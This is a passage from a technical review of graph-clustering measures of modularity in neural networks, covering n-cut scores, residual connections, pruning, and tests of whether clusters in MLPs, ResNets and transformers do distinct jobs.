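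to the n-cut. Compare this with a graph of two real communities of equal size, in which a node is four times as likely to link to a member of its own community as to a member of the other. Each community adds 0.2, while a dangling set of four nodes adds only 0.14.

In random graphs with many sparsely connected nodes, the expected number of dangling sets provably grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Each pair of dangling sets produces a small eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors that spectral clustering uses may describe only these sets.

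An MLP at 90 per cent sparsity is much denser than these graphs. But if its weights are heavy-tailed, with a few large and most of the others close to zero, counting edges overstates how well connected it is. For example, if two neurons are joined by a weight of 1 and each have other edges totalling 0.05, the pair as a cluster adds 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, to the n-cut.

Heavy tails probably explain the strange results for L₁ regularisation, where the pruned networks had an average n-cut of 10.06 and their copies one of 2.72. For example, suppose each matrix between hidden layers of 256 neurons has 64 large weights. If these lie in random positions, about 24 of those in a middle matrix share no neuron with any other large weight. Each of the 24 joins a pair of neurons that can be split off with little increase in the n-cut, and the algorithm needs only 12 clusters. If training concentrated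 the 64 weights between 8 neurons in one layer and 8 in the next, they form a single block with no such pairs.

On this account, the shuffled copies score low because shuffling scatters the large weights, not because it creates modules, so the trained network could still have modules despite its higher score. The account doesn't explain why pruning raised the trained networks' n-cut from 9.06 to 10.06. The algorithm may have missed a better division, since the measured value is only an upper bound on the lowest possible n-cut.

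L₂ regularisation caused a different problem. Filan and colleagues occasionally found trained networks with an n-cut near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, since the low values didn't reflect the bulk of the network. That reason is reasonable, but retraining selects networks by their n-cut. It would also miss a network with only two or three disconnected groups, whose n-cut would be well above zero but two or three points lower than expected from the rest of the network.

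### Adding a small constant

Statisticians met the same problem in sparse social networks. Amini, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-likelihood methods for community detection in large sparse networks*, noticed that spectral clustering does poorly when nodes have fewer than about five edges on average, probably because the graph has many disconnected pieces. They weakly link all the pieces by adding a small constant to every entry of the adjacency matrix. The constant is a quarter of the average degree divided by the number of nodes, and it worked well even when the average degree was close to 1.

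Even when every entry is filled in for a large graph, the software never has to store the full table. It only multiplies the table by vectors, and the constant part of that product is a multiple of the sum of the vector's entries.

Zhang and Rohe explain why the remedy works. If each of the $N^2$ entries grows by $\tau/N$, a cluster $S$ contributes

$$\frac{W(S,\bar S)+\frac{\tau}{N}|S||\bar S|}{\mathrm{vol}(S)+\tau|S|},$$

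where $|S|$ is its number of nodes. The constant has the greatest effect on sets with few edges per node. Consider a graph of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 20 and two equal communities, each with a fifth of its volume leading out. One community also contains a detached chain of three nodes joined by edges of strength 1.

| τ | n-cut: chain against the rest | n-cut: two communities |
|---|---|---|
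| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Without the constant, the chain has a lower n-cut than the communities. With τ = 2, the communities have the lower n-cut, and their score has hardly changed. With τ = 20, they still do, but half of the graph's edge strength is artificial, and their score is much closer to 1, the value for two halves without structure.

Zhang and Rohe tested the method on 37 real networks, including social networks and road maps. They hid half the edges, clustered the graph formed by the rest, and scored the clusters on the hidden edges. Ordinary spectral clustering tended to split off sets of a few hundred nodes or fewer, and some of these sets contained none of the hidden edges. With the constant, the smaller cluster typically had thousands of nodes. The calculation was also roughly eight times as fast in a version that adds τ only to the degrees,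 which gave the same clusters.

They set τ to the average degree, a rule of thumb from earlier work. Their theory gives a range for τ that depends on the average degrees of the scraps and of the cluster being sought, but they acknowledge that this range is hard to use in practice.

In a weight graph, the artificial edges also join neurons in the same layer and in distant layers, where the network has no weights. They favour clusters with equal numbers of nodes, and 784 of the 1,818 nodes in the MLPs of Filan and colleagues are pixels. They also make small modules that really are separate harder to find. Adding the constant only between neighbouring layers would preserve the layered pattern, although the theory doesn't cover that version. The final n-cut should be calculated on the original graph, as in the tests by Zhang and Rohe, because artificial edges change the score.

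### Pruning until the parts of a task separate

An n-cut of 0 is sometimes correct. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained MLPs to classify two MNIST digits side by side, with ten outputs for each digit. The task doesn't require the two digits to interact, and after pruning, 33 of 36 networks consisted of two completely separate modules.

Ordinary training doesn't produce this separation. In a smaller test, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and two others only on the last two. Patil and colleagues multiplied the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output, then added up the products for each input-output pair. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the totals for unrelated pairs were not reliably smaller than those for related ones. The absolute weights of a dense network can therefore fail to show that an output is completely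 independent of an input.

Their method stops pruning when accuracy suffers, not at a fixed sparsity.

1. Remove the hidden neurons whose silencing would change the loss on the validation data least, according to an estimate from activity times gradient. Retrain, and repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy (or a set target, 99 per cent for the two digits).
2. Go back to the last successful network, halve the number removed per round, and continue until removing even one neuron fails.
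3. Do the same for single weights, starting with the smallest.
4. Group the neurons in each layer by which later neurons they can reach, and merge groups in neighbouring layers if most of their edges run between them.

The order of the steps matters. When only weights were pruned, the early rounds removed some edges from every neuron, and the networks failed to concentrate a densely connected step of the computation in a few shared neurons. The last step replaces n-cut, so disconnected fragments of the graph can't distort a score.

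The method has limits even on small tasks. In a harder task that combined two digits through several logical functions, it often put the neurons of the middle layers into one module. The modules it found also depended on the network's depth, and every round of pruning requires retraining the network.

In a related task, Filan and colleagues had networks add two digits shown side by side and give the last digit of the sum. Pruned to 90 per cent, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the values were 8.92 and 9.04. The gap was larger for the addition task, which gives each half more independent work, but those networks were still far from forming two separate modules. They couldn't separate completely, because every output depends on both digits.

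A more radical approach is to train the network with sparse weights instead of pruning it afterwards. Zhang describes how Gao and colleagues trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero. On simple text-prediction tasks, the smallest part of the model that could do the task had about one sixteenth as many edges as in dense models of equal quality. This result doesn't show whether the edges divide better into clusters. Zhang's own pruned models needed no fewer nodes for their decisions than the original. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparse weights, while pruning only removes weights from one that dense training has already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch would test this.

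## Residual connections: what becomes a node and what becomes an edge

Vision transformers, like most large networks, have connections that appear in no weight matrix, so pruning cannot remove them and a weight graph has no edges for them. A residual connection carries a block's input past the block and adds it to the block's output. If $x$ is the input and $f(x)$ is what the block computes from it, the next block receives

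$$x' = x + f(x).$$

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, all blocks share one running sum of this kind, called the residual stream. Each block reads the current sum and adds its own result. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) writes the sum that reaches any layer as exactly the initial encoding of the text plus everything earlier components have added. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the stream has 768 coordinates.

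Each coordinate of the new sum receives 1 times the same coordinate of the old sum and 0 times every other coordinate. The link is therefore an identity matrix, whose entries the architecture fixes and training never changes. Whoever builds the graph can write a 1 there, or any other number, but no learned weight settles which. (The few shortcuts in a convolutional ResNet that change the number of channels do have learned weights, which convert like any others.)

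### Zero, one or infinity

The options differ in the strength $c$ of the identity link. We can compare them by giving every block its own copies of the stream's coordinates, one set that its hidden neurons read from and one set that they write to. The next block reads the sum of the two sets, so each coordinate has two identity links from one block to the next.

This example has a residual stream of two coordinates and twelve blocks. Each block has two hidden neurons and the weights of the running example, 3 between equal indices and 1 otherwise. One division separates the two strands through all twelve blocks, and the other splits the network by depth, with six blocks on each side. The division into strands cuts learned weights with a total strength of 48, and the split by depth cuts four identity links with a total strength of $4c$. Every cluster in both divisions has a volume of $192+44c$,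 which gives the following n-cuts.

| Identity link | Split by depth | Two strands |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c = 1 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| c = 12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| c = 100 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| copies merged | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With $c=0$, every use of a unit is a separate node, as Hod and colleagues chose for ResNets. If no edge joins the copies, the graph splits into one disconnected piece per block. Making each of GPT-2 small's 12 MLP blocks its own cluster would then give an n-cut of 0, both before and after training.

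Clustering each MLP block on its own, as Zhang did, avoids this outcome. Each stream coordinate then has an input node before the block and an output node after it, and the two can fall in different clusters. Zhang's pruning results therefore apply to modules within single blocks and don't show whether any module spans several.

A cluster made of one block may be a real module. *Branch Specialization* describes residual blocks as branches that run partly in parallel, and reports that blocks typically specialise in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152. One hypothesis in the paper is that a layer's exact depth matters less in such networks, so the branching matters more than the sequence. But partitioning a graph with $c=0$ returns the blocks whatever the weights are, so this result is not evidence for the hypothesis.

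With $c=1$, the links between successive blocks are weak, so a split by depth cuts little weight. Splitting the network into strands gives a lower n-cut than splitting it by depth only when $c$ exceeds 12, the number of blocks. This threshold grows with depth because each added block adds learned weight between the strands, while a split by depth still cuts the same four links.

Merging the copies into one node per coordinate is the practical way to let $c$ go to infinity, so that no division can separate them. A large finite $c$ has a different effect, because the identity links add volume and lower the score. At $c=100$ the strands score 0.02, although a quarter of the learned weight crosses between them. Merging removes the identity links and brings the score back to 0.50.

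Merging also removes depth from the graph, because every hidden neuron has edges to the same two stream nodes, whichever block it belongs to. Splitting the hidden neurons by depth, with one stream node on each side, scores 1.00, the value for no structure. If a merged graph of a real network split by depth, it would mean that early and late blocks use different coordinates.

The drawback of merging is that the stream's coordinates become hubs. In GPT-2 small, counting only the MLP blocks, each of the 768 stream nodes has edges to all 36,864 hidden neurons, and the average degree of the stream nodes is 48 times that of the neurons. A cluster without a stream node has no internal edges and adds 1 to the n-cut. The merged graph also contains paths that no signal can take, such as one from a neuron in the last block through a shared coordinate to a neuron in the first.

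The best argument for merging comes from *Interfaces and Modules*, which builds graphs for a different purpose, so that a second network can predict properties of the first, such as its accuracy. Each node in these graphs, called an interface, is a whole set of coordinates that must be reordered together to keep the network's function unchanged. A residual connection adds coordinate 5 of a block's output to coordinate 5 of its input, so reordering the stream at one block requires the same reordering at all of them. The entire residual stream is therefore a single interface.

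A transformer with 85 million parameters has 301 interfaces, one for the stream and 25 for each of its 12 blocks, while a graph of its individual neurons would have about 84,000 nodes. Cutting the interface graph would only sort whole layers into groups, so it can't replace the weight graph, but it does show which copies belong together. ResNet-18, for instance, has 12 interfaces, with one stream for each of its four channel widths and one hidden layer inside each of its eight blocks.

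### How strong a 1 is

A natural strength for an identity edge is 1, its true coefficient in the sum. Its relative strength then depends on whether the other edges use absolute or squared weights. A stream coordinate in GPT-2 small has 3,072 weights into each MLP block. Suppose these follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, a common choice for the starting weights of language models. Their absolute values add up to about 49, far more than the identity edge. If the weights are squared, the total is only about 1.2, and the identity edge is nearly as strong as all the others together.

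The comparison also depends on an arbitrary scale. Most transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, so multiplying everything written to the stream by ten barely changes the outputs. However, it makes all the writing edges ten times as strong relative to the skip connection's weight of 1.

Measurements of how signals pass through a block suggest that the identity link needs a different edge strength at each depth. For Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian of each layer, from the stream before it to the stream after it. This Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the contribution of the layer's own computation. The size of that contribution, as a fraction of the size of the whole Jacobian, fell from 0.963 to 0.518 over the depth of the model. If the two parts are roughly uncorrelated, the identity link accounts for about 7 per cent of the Jacobian's squared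 size when the fraction is 0.963 and 73 per cent when it is 0.518. An edge strength that suits the early layers would therefore be far too weak for the late ones.

### The ImageNet networks

Filan and colleagues clustered six convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, again with 12 clusters, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies. The VGG networks are plain chains of layers. The ResNets have residual connections, and Inception-V3 has parallel branches. The last column gives the n-cut one would expect from layer slices alone, and is not from their paper.

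| Network | Layers of channels | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Slices, ignoring skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 13 | 7.80 | 8.21 ± 0.02 | 8.50 |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 7.33 | 7.66 ± 0.04 | 7.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 17 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.50 |
| ResNet-34 | 33 | 6.32 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 4.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 49 | 4.13 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 2.74 |
| Inception-V3 | – | 2.91 | 2.94 ± 0.01 | – |

ResNet-50 has barely half the n-cut of VGG-16, and its greater depth is a simpler explanation than residual networks being much more modular. If all layer totals are equal, a slice of $n$ layers in the interior of the network adds $1/n$ to the n-cut, and a slice at either end adds $1/(2n-1)$. More layers allow thicker slices, which lower the score. If a network is too shallow for 12 useful slices, some slices have to be divided into modules to make up the remaining clusters, each of which adds 1 when the weights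 have no structure. The last column gives the lowest total under these rules.

For the VGG networks, which have no skip connections, the calculation comes close to the n-cuts of the shuffled copies. It also fits untrained VGGs with 13 convolutional layers, giving 8.50 where Filan and colleagues measured n-cuts between 8.45 and 8.63.

The spread of the shuffled copies' scores is further evidence for slices. Shuffling doesn't affect slices, so if all 12 clusters are slices, every copy should get almost the same score. Twelve slices of at least two layers each need 24 layers. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 are deep enough, but the VGGs and ResNet-18 are not. The copies' scores vary by only 0.001 for the two deeper ResNets, compared with 0.28 for ResNet-18.

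Depth doesn't explain how high the scores are, though. A plain chain as deep as ResNet-34 should score about 4.2, but ResNet-34's copies score 6.4. For ResNet-50, the figures are 2.7 and 4.2. Extra edges from the skip connections would raise the score, because a boundary between slices would have to cut them too. Uneven layer totals could also raise it.

Filan and colleagues don't describe how they turned the skips into edges, but their scores make it unlikely that they left the residual blocks disconnected or merged all the copies of each channel that the skips link. ResNet-34 has 16 residual blocks, so if these were disconnected, 12 clusters could reach an n-cut of 0. Merging all the copies would leave four streams, one for each channel width, and every hidden channel inside a block would have edges only to those streams. At most four clusters could form around the streams, so structureless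 weights would have an n-cut of 8 or more. The graph was probably somewhere between these extremes, and the code that accompanies the paper should show how they built it.

The comparison with shuffled copies is a poor measure of the size of the effect here. ResNet-50 had a lower n-cut than all 100 of its copies, by dozens of standard deviations, yet 34.4 per cent of its half-edges leave their cluster, compared with 34.9 per cent in the copies. The copies vary so little that even a trivial difference passes the test. For Inception-V3, Filan and colleagues attribute the low n-cut to the architecture.

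### Rotating the stream

In a transformer, every option so far has a deeper problem, because the coordinates of the stream are to some extent arbitrary. Let $Q$ be a rotation of the stream. Multiply everything that any component writes by $Q$, and multiply the weights that read from the stream by $Q^\top$, which undoes it. A reader with weights $R$ then computes

$$(RQ^\top)(Qx)=Rx,$$

exactly as before. The identity link needs no adjustment, because the rotation of a sum is the sum of the rotations.

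Layer normalisation could make the network's outputs change when the stream is rotated. It subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each by a learned factor, and the subtraction and multiplication treat some directions differently from others. Wang folds both into the weights that read from the stream and removes the average from everything written to it. This leaves only the division. The divisor depends on the length of the stream vector, which no rotation changes, so one can then rotate the stream without changing the network's outputs.

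A rotation still changes the absolute-weight graph. A neuron with reading weights (1, 0) takes input only from the first coordinate. After a 45-degree rotation, its weights are (0.71, 0.71), so it has equally strong edges to two coordinates and its degree has risen from 1 to 1.41. Squaring the weights would keep the degree at 1 but still split it between the two coordinates.

Rotation can also destroy clusters. In the merged twelve-block example, one hidden neuron of each block has reading and writing weights (3, 1) and the other has (1, 3). After a rotation by 45 degrees, both have absolute weights of 2.83 to one coordinate and 1.41 to the other, so their edges in the graph are identical. The network still computes the same function, but no two-way division now has an n-cut below 1, whereas the division into strands had an n-cut of 0.5 before.

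The best argument for using the coordinates as they are is that training doesn't pick the rotation at random. In GPT-2 small, a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. When Wang deleted the two largest, the model lost 57.5 per cent of its ability to copy text from earlier in the same prompt. Deleting two random directions reduced that ability by 0.2 per cent. So at least some coordinates stand out, though this doesn't show that the other 766 are meaningful units. Fernando and Guitchounts avoid calling the coordinates "neurons" and describe them as bookkeeping channels of a shared workspace. Their communities consist of these channels, and a rotation would change the correlations used to find those communities.

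Convolutional ResNets mostly avoid the problem because they apply ReLU to each channel of the stream separately, and a rotation would mix the channels before ReLU acts on them.

### Multiplying weights across blocks

The graph can leave out the stream's coordinates and connect neurons directly. Suppose a hidden neuron writes to the stream in the direction $w$, and a neuron in a later block reads from it in the direction $r$. The edge between them can have strength $|r\cdot w|$, which is the size of the change in the later neuron's summed input when the earlier neuron's value rises by one and everything else stays the same. Rotating the stream rotates both vectors together, so the edge strength stays the same.

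In the example, two neurons in different blocks have a product of 3·3 + 1·1 = 10 if they have the same index and 3·1 + 1·3 = 6 if not. Splitting the network into its strands gives an n-cut of 0.75, with or without the rotation. Splitting the blocks by depth gives 1.09, because every block now has edges to all the others, so the split also cuts edges between distant blocks. The strands are less distinct than in the merged graph because the weak weights also add to the products between neurons in different strands.

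Wang uses a normalised version, based on a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 for pairs of attention heads. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. If $W$ is the matrix with which a component writes and $R$ the one with which another reads, their coupling is

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

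where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons it is the absolute cosine of the angle between $r$ and $w$. Dividing by the norms also removes the scale of each component, so rescaling a ReLU neuron has no effect. The drawback is that a neuron that writes almost nothing counts as much as one that writes a great deal.

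The main drawback is that the graph is dense. GPT-2 small has about 57 million weights in its MLP blocks, but 623 million pairs of neurons in different blocks, 11 times as many. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of blocks, and Pythia-6.9B has 133 billion. Most of these pairs reflect little meaningful connection, since even two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.04 in magnitude.

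The threshold can at least be set from the known chance level. Random directions would produce almost no pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.23, while GPT-2 small has 78,861 such pairs. The connections also seem to be in use, since pairs above 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But keeping only the pairs above 0.23 leaves each neuron with 4.3 edges on average, so spectral clustering would probably need either the small constant that Amini and colleagues add to the adjacency matrix or a lower threshold, which would let in more noise.

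The products also leave out the division in layer normalisation, which can't be folded into fixed weights. This doesn't change the ranking of edges into a single reader, since the division scales them all equally, but N-cut adds up edges into readers at different depths. If the stream is typically larger in late layers, where many components have written to it, the unnormalised products overstate the edges into those layers. Wang's coupling has no such built-in trend, but only because it leaves out strength.

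A large product also doesn't guarantee that a signal arrives, because components in between can cancel it by writing its opposite. Wang therefore describes the map as one of potential connections, and leaves finding which ones carry signals to methods that use activity.

### The attention heads of GPT-2

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so its head graph is small enough to inspect. A head can influence any head in a later layer through that head's queries, keys or values, which gives 28,512 possible connections. Nearly half of these exceed chance by at least two standard deviations, so chance is a poor threshold. Wang instead compares each connection with others of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart, and keeps the 1,051 that stand out. An edge's weight is the number of connections kept between its two heads, from 1 to 3.

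The largest connected part has 133 heads and 717 edges. Wang divided it with the Louvain algorithm, which maximises modularity instead of minimising n-cut, and found five communities of between 19 and 38 heads. Each spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so they are not layer slices. The method makes slices unlikely from the start, since it compares each pair only with others at the same distance.

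The head graph's modularity of 0.283 is not evidence of communities by itself. A random graph with 133 nodes and 717 edges of equal strength reaches about 0.27 by a standard approximation, and unequal strengths would tend to raise that. Randomly rewiring the head graph while keeping each head's number of edges would give a proper baseline.

Other features of the result are harder to attribute to chance. Nine of ten runs with different random seeds gave five communities, and one gave six. Agreement with the first run averaged 0.84 on an index where 1 means identical divisions and 0 means no better than chance. All five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, fell into one community in every run. Five heads drawn at random would all land in the same community about once in 440 draws. This comparison makes the result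 look a little stronger than it is, because heads that do the same job tend to read from the same sources, which alone can put them in one community.

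## Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

N-cut measures edge strengths, so a group of neurons can have a low n-cut without doing anything useful. In the earlier network with y = 3h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃, the division with the lowest n-cut puts x, h₁, h₂ and y in one cluster. Silencing h₁ and h₂ together never changes the output, because their contributions cancel. Silencing h₁ and h₃, which are in different clusters, changes the output whenever x or z is positive.

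Evidence that a conversion has found functional parts would have to come from outside the graph.

- Removing a cluster should damage one ability and leave the others mostly intact. Removing any large group does some harm, so the comparison has to be with random groups of the same size.
- The neurons in a cluster should respond to shared features of the input.
- The clusters should survive changes of conversion that have no bearing on function, such as rescaling neurons or swapping one reasonable edge strength for another.

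### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether clusters are important, meaning that removing one lowers accuracy, and coherent, meaning that its neurons respond to the same features. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers of several sizes, using both weight graphs and correlation graphs, which link neurons whose activity rises and falls together. They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and those trained on ImageNet into 32. They then split every cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. The test therefore doesn't show whether the pieces of one cluster work together across layers.

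A group's importance is the drop in test accuracy when all weights into and out of it are set to zero. The main measure of coherence is a visualisation score, found by optimising an input image to make the group's pre-ReLU totals as large as possible in absolute size. A high score means that a single image can drive the whole group. Two further measures are the gap between the classes that zeroing the weights harms most and least, and how firmly the network assigns the optimised image to one class.

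Each group is ranked with 19 random groups, and its rank among the 20 gives a percentile $p$, which is low for the most important or coherent groups. The Fisher statistic is the average of $-\ln p$. It would average 0.98 for random groups and would be 3.69 if every group ranked first. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the group's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of the 19 random groups it is ranked with. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means a score about 10 per cent higher than the random mean.

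The table gives the Fisher statistic followed by the effect measure, for graphs of the whole network.

| Network | Importance: weights | Importance: correlations | Visualisation: weights | Visualisation: correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.34 / 1.02 |
| small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 2.34 / 1.33 |
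| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.82 / 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 / 1.06 | 1.87 / 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.30 / 0.98 | – | – |

All the Fisher statistics are above 0.98, but many of the effect measures are below 1. Both can be true because $-\ln p$ rises far more for a very good rank than it falls for a bad one. If half the groups ranked above all the groups they were compared with and the other half ranked below all of theirs, the Fisher statistic would still be 1.86. So highly important groups are more common in the partitions than chance would produce, but the typical group is often no more important than a random one. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop version of the work by Casper, Hod and colleagues, makes a stronger claim, describing image classifiers as "often highly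 clusterable and locally specialized".

Weight graphs had the higher Fisher statistic for importance in four of the five networks tested, all but the small CNN. Correlation graphs did much better on visualisation in the CIFAR-10 network, and the two were close in the other networks. Part of that advantage comes from the test itself, because correlation graphs group neurons whose pre-ReLU totals move together in either direction, and the visualisation score measures whether one image can push those same totals far from zero.

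Neither graph produced clusters tied to particular classes. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistic for differences between classes was 0.49 with weights and 0.63 with correlations, so removing a cluster's piece hurt performance more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. Of all the measures, this one comes closest to testing whether a cluster supports one ability.

The apparent exception is the weight graph of the CIFAR-10 network, which has a Fisher statistic of 2.12 for the gap between classes but an effect measure of only 0.41. The effect measure is an average, and a group that outranks every group it is compared with contributes at least 1 to it, so at most about 41 per cent of the groups can have ranked that high. The rest must have ranked about as well as chance while showing almost no gap between classes. That could happen if removing most groups from this network has almost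 no effect, so that the ranks depend on tiny differences.

Redundancy could also explain a cluster's importance. If a cluster contains all of a group of near-identical neurons, removing the cluster deletes every copy, while removing a random group of neurons usually leaves some behind. Hod and colleagues reply that correlation graphs should pick up copies more readily than weight graphs, yet their clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. They also trained networks without dropout or L₂ regularisation, which should have fewer copies, and report that these often scored higher. But the paper gives identical figures for those networks in the removal and visualisation tests. At least one set must be an error, which makes the second argument hard to assess.

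Shared features were easiest to see in MLPs trained to add two digits shown side by side. Almost all first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more selectively than random groups. This division of labour is real, but it is easy to find in the first layer because the pixels are nodes in the weight graph, so neurons with strong weights from the left half tend to be grouped together.

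### Training networks to have separate clusters

If the clusters in ordinary networks are too entangled to specialise, training networks to keep clusters separate might help. Golechha and colleagues divided layers into four equal blocks and rewarded networks for keeping squared weight inside the blocks. They then switched off either one block or all but one. On CIFAR-10, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another recognised ships well by itself.

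Networks trained without the reward, and divided into the same kind of arbitrary blocks, also had blocks that specialised in classes. Class specialisation is therefore weak evidence that a block is a module, unless it is stronger than in arbitrary blocks.

Results for the language models were similar. Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, showed hardly any specialisation by question type with or without the reward, and performed worse with it. In GPT-2, the reward reduced overlap. Most text samples that a single block could predict were predictable by only one or two of the four, whereas in the ordinary model three or four blocks could each predict a large fraction. But with the reward, about 80 per cent of the samples could not be predicted by any single block.

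Clustered networks did have smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to the network's answer and counted the parameters that remained. The circuits of ordinary networks had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those of clustered networks. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different blocks, so the reward cannot have caused this just by setting weights to zero. Training must have reorganised the rest of the computation. Smaller circuits would make the computation for each class easier to trace, even if the blocks have no distinct jobs.

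In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) retested this kind of training on 100 ImageNet classes and compared it with their own method, in which blocks compete for each image and only the most active one stays on. They measured how much knowing the most active block reduces uncertainty about the image's class, which for four blocks can be at most 1.39 nats (a unit of information). They also assigned each class to the block that was most active on the largest number of its images, then removed a block and compared the accuracy lost on that block's classes with the accuracy lost on all others.

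| Training | Class information, second layer | Extra loss on own classes, second layer | Extra loss on own classes, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.036 nats | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| clustered weights | 0.049 nats | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| competing blocks | 0.649 nats | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

The first column supports the finding that clustered weights bring almost no specialisation. The removal test suggests more specialisation, since clustered networks had about twice the extra loss of ordinary ones in both layers. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that a few blocks owned most of the classes in the clustered networks. In the third layer, the classes were split as unevenly as if only 1.7 of the four blocks owned any, so the averages come from a lopsided division. Even so, whether clustered networks appear to specialise varies with whether one looks at which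 block is most active or at which block the classes depend on.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) examined how separate modules must be to do distinct jobs. They built networks from two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each, gave each module its own handwritten digit, and varied the fraction of possible connections between the modules. To solve the task, the modules needed to share little more than whether their digits were odd or even. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by reading digits from each module's activity, by silencing modules, and by correlating activity while holding one digit fixed.

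In the toy networks, specialisation stayed weak even when modularity passed 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. For two modules of equal volume, the n-cut is 1 minus twice the modularity, so a modularity of 0.4 corresponds to an n-cut of 0.2. A tenth of each module's connections then leave it, which is a fifth of the share expected with no structure. In the unpruned MLPs of Filan and colleagues, the share of edge strength leaving a cluster is about nine tenths of what would be expected with no structure. The comparison is rough, because the toy-network measure uses the number of connections and not their strength, but the gap is large. Specialisation also required digits that varied independently, and was stronger when neurons or connections were scarce.

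### Class circuits in a pruned vision transformer

Pruning raises relative clusterability even when clusterability isn't rewarded. Zhang tested whether the decisions of a vision transformer became simpler as its weights became more modular. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that can still reproduce the model's decision about one class when the activity of every other node is replaced by its average. The model has 74,160 nodes. A node may be, for example, a hidden unit of an MLP block or the whole query of an attention head.

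The comparison between dense and pruned models works as follows.

1. Attach a learned switch to every node, and train the switches so that the remaining nodes reproduce the model's own yes-or-no decisions about the class. A penalty discourages keeping many nodes.
2. Measure each circuit's fidelity by Cohen's κ, which is the agreement with the full model beyond chance, divided by the most that could exceed chance. If circuit and model each say yes to half the images and agree on 89 per cent of them, κ is (0.89 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.78.
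3. For each class, take the lowest κ among the compared models as the common target.
4. Trim every model's circuit to the smallest size that still reaches the target.

Matching the circuits' faithfulness (κ) matters because a circuit can always be made smaller by letting it reproduce its model less well. For the American alligator class, the dense model's circuit had a κ of 0.72, and the least faithful circuit, from a model pruned to 90 per cent, had a κ of 0.68. Trimming the dense model's circuit to the common target reduced it from 16.7 to 15.8 per cent of all nodes.

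Zhang also had to prevent an artefact of layer normalisation, which divides activations by their spread. Switching nodes off shrinks that spread, so the division amplifies the remaining nodes and lets a few have the effect of many. Without a correction, this could make pruned circuits look smaller than dense ones. Zhang therefore kept the divisor at or above its value in the full model.

Across 100 classes, dense circuits contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes on average. Circuits in the models pruned with Wanda were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or about 420 to 620 nodes. They contained roughly three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

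Part of the growth came from retraining. In a separate comparison at 70 per cent sparsity, retraining the dense model without pruning added 0.24 points, and pruning added another 0.58. The growth also depends somewhat on the method used to silence nodes. When Zhang replaced a node's activity with values from other images instead of averages, one model pruned to 90 per cent no longer differed clearly from the dense one. The safer conclusion is that pruning did not make circuits smaller, even though it made the weight graphs more modular.

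A restoration test supports the view that the classes depend on these circuits. Zhang pruned the model without retraining, then restored only the weights inside one class's dense circuit. This undid 93 per cent of the damage to the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent. Damage was measured by the probability the model gave the correct class.

The circuits for different classes also overlap. In the dense model, 2.66 per cent of all nodes belonged to at least 90 of the 100 circuits, about 14 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share. Normalised cut, like any partition, puts each neuron in exactly one cluster, so it cannot assign a shared node to every class whose circuit includes it.

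### The wrong tasks or the wrong granularity

Most of these tests equate a job with an object class or a subject category, but a network may divide its work differently. A group of neurons that detects curves would help the network recognise many classes. Removing it would hurt them fairly evenly, so the group would fail a test for class specialisation even though it has a clear job. Golechha and colleagues say they may have looked at the wrong level of granularity, and suggest detecting subtasks automatically instead of specifying them in advance.

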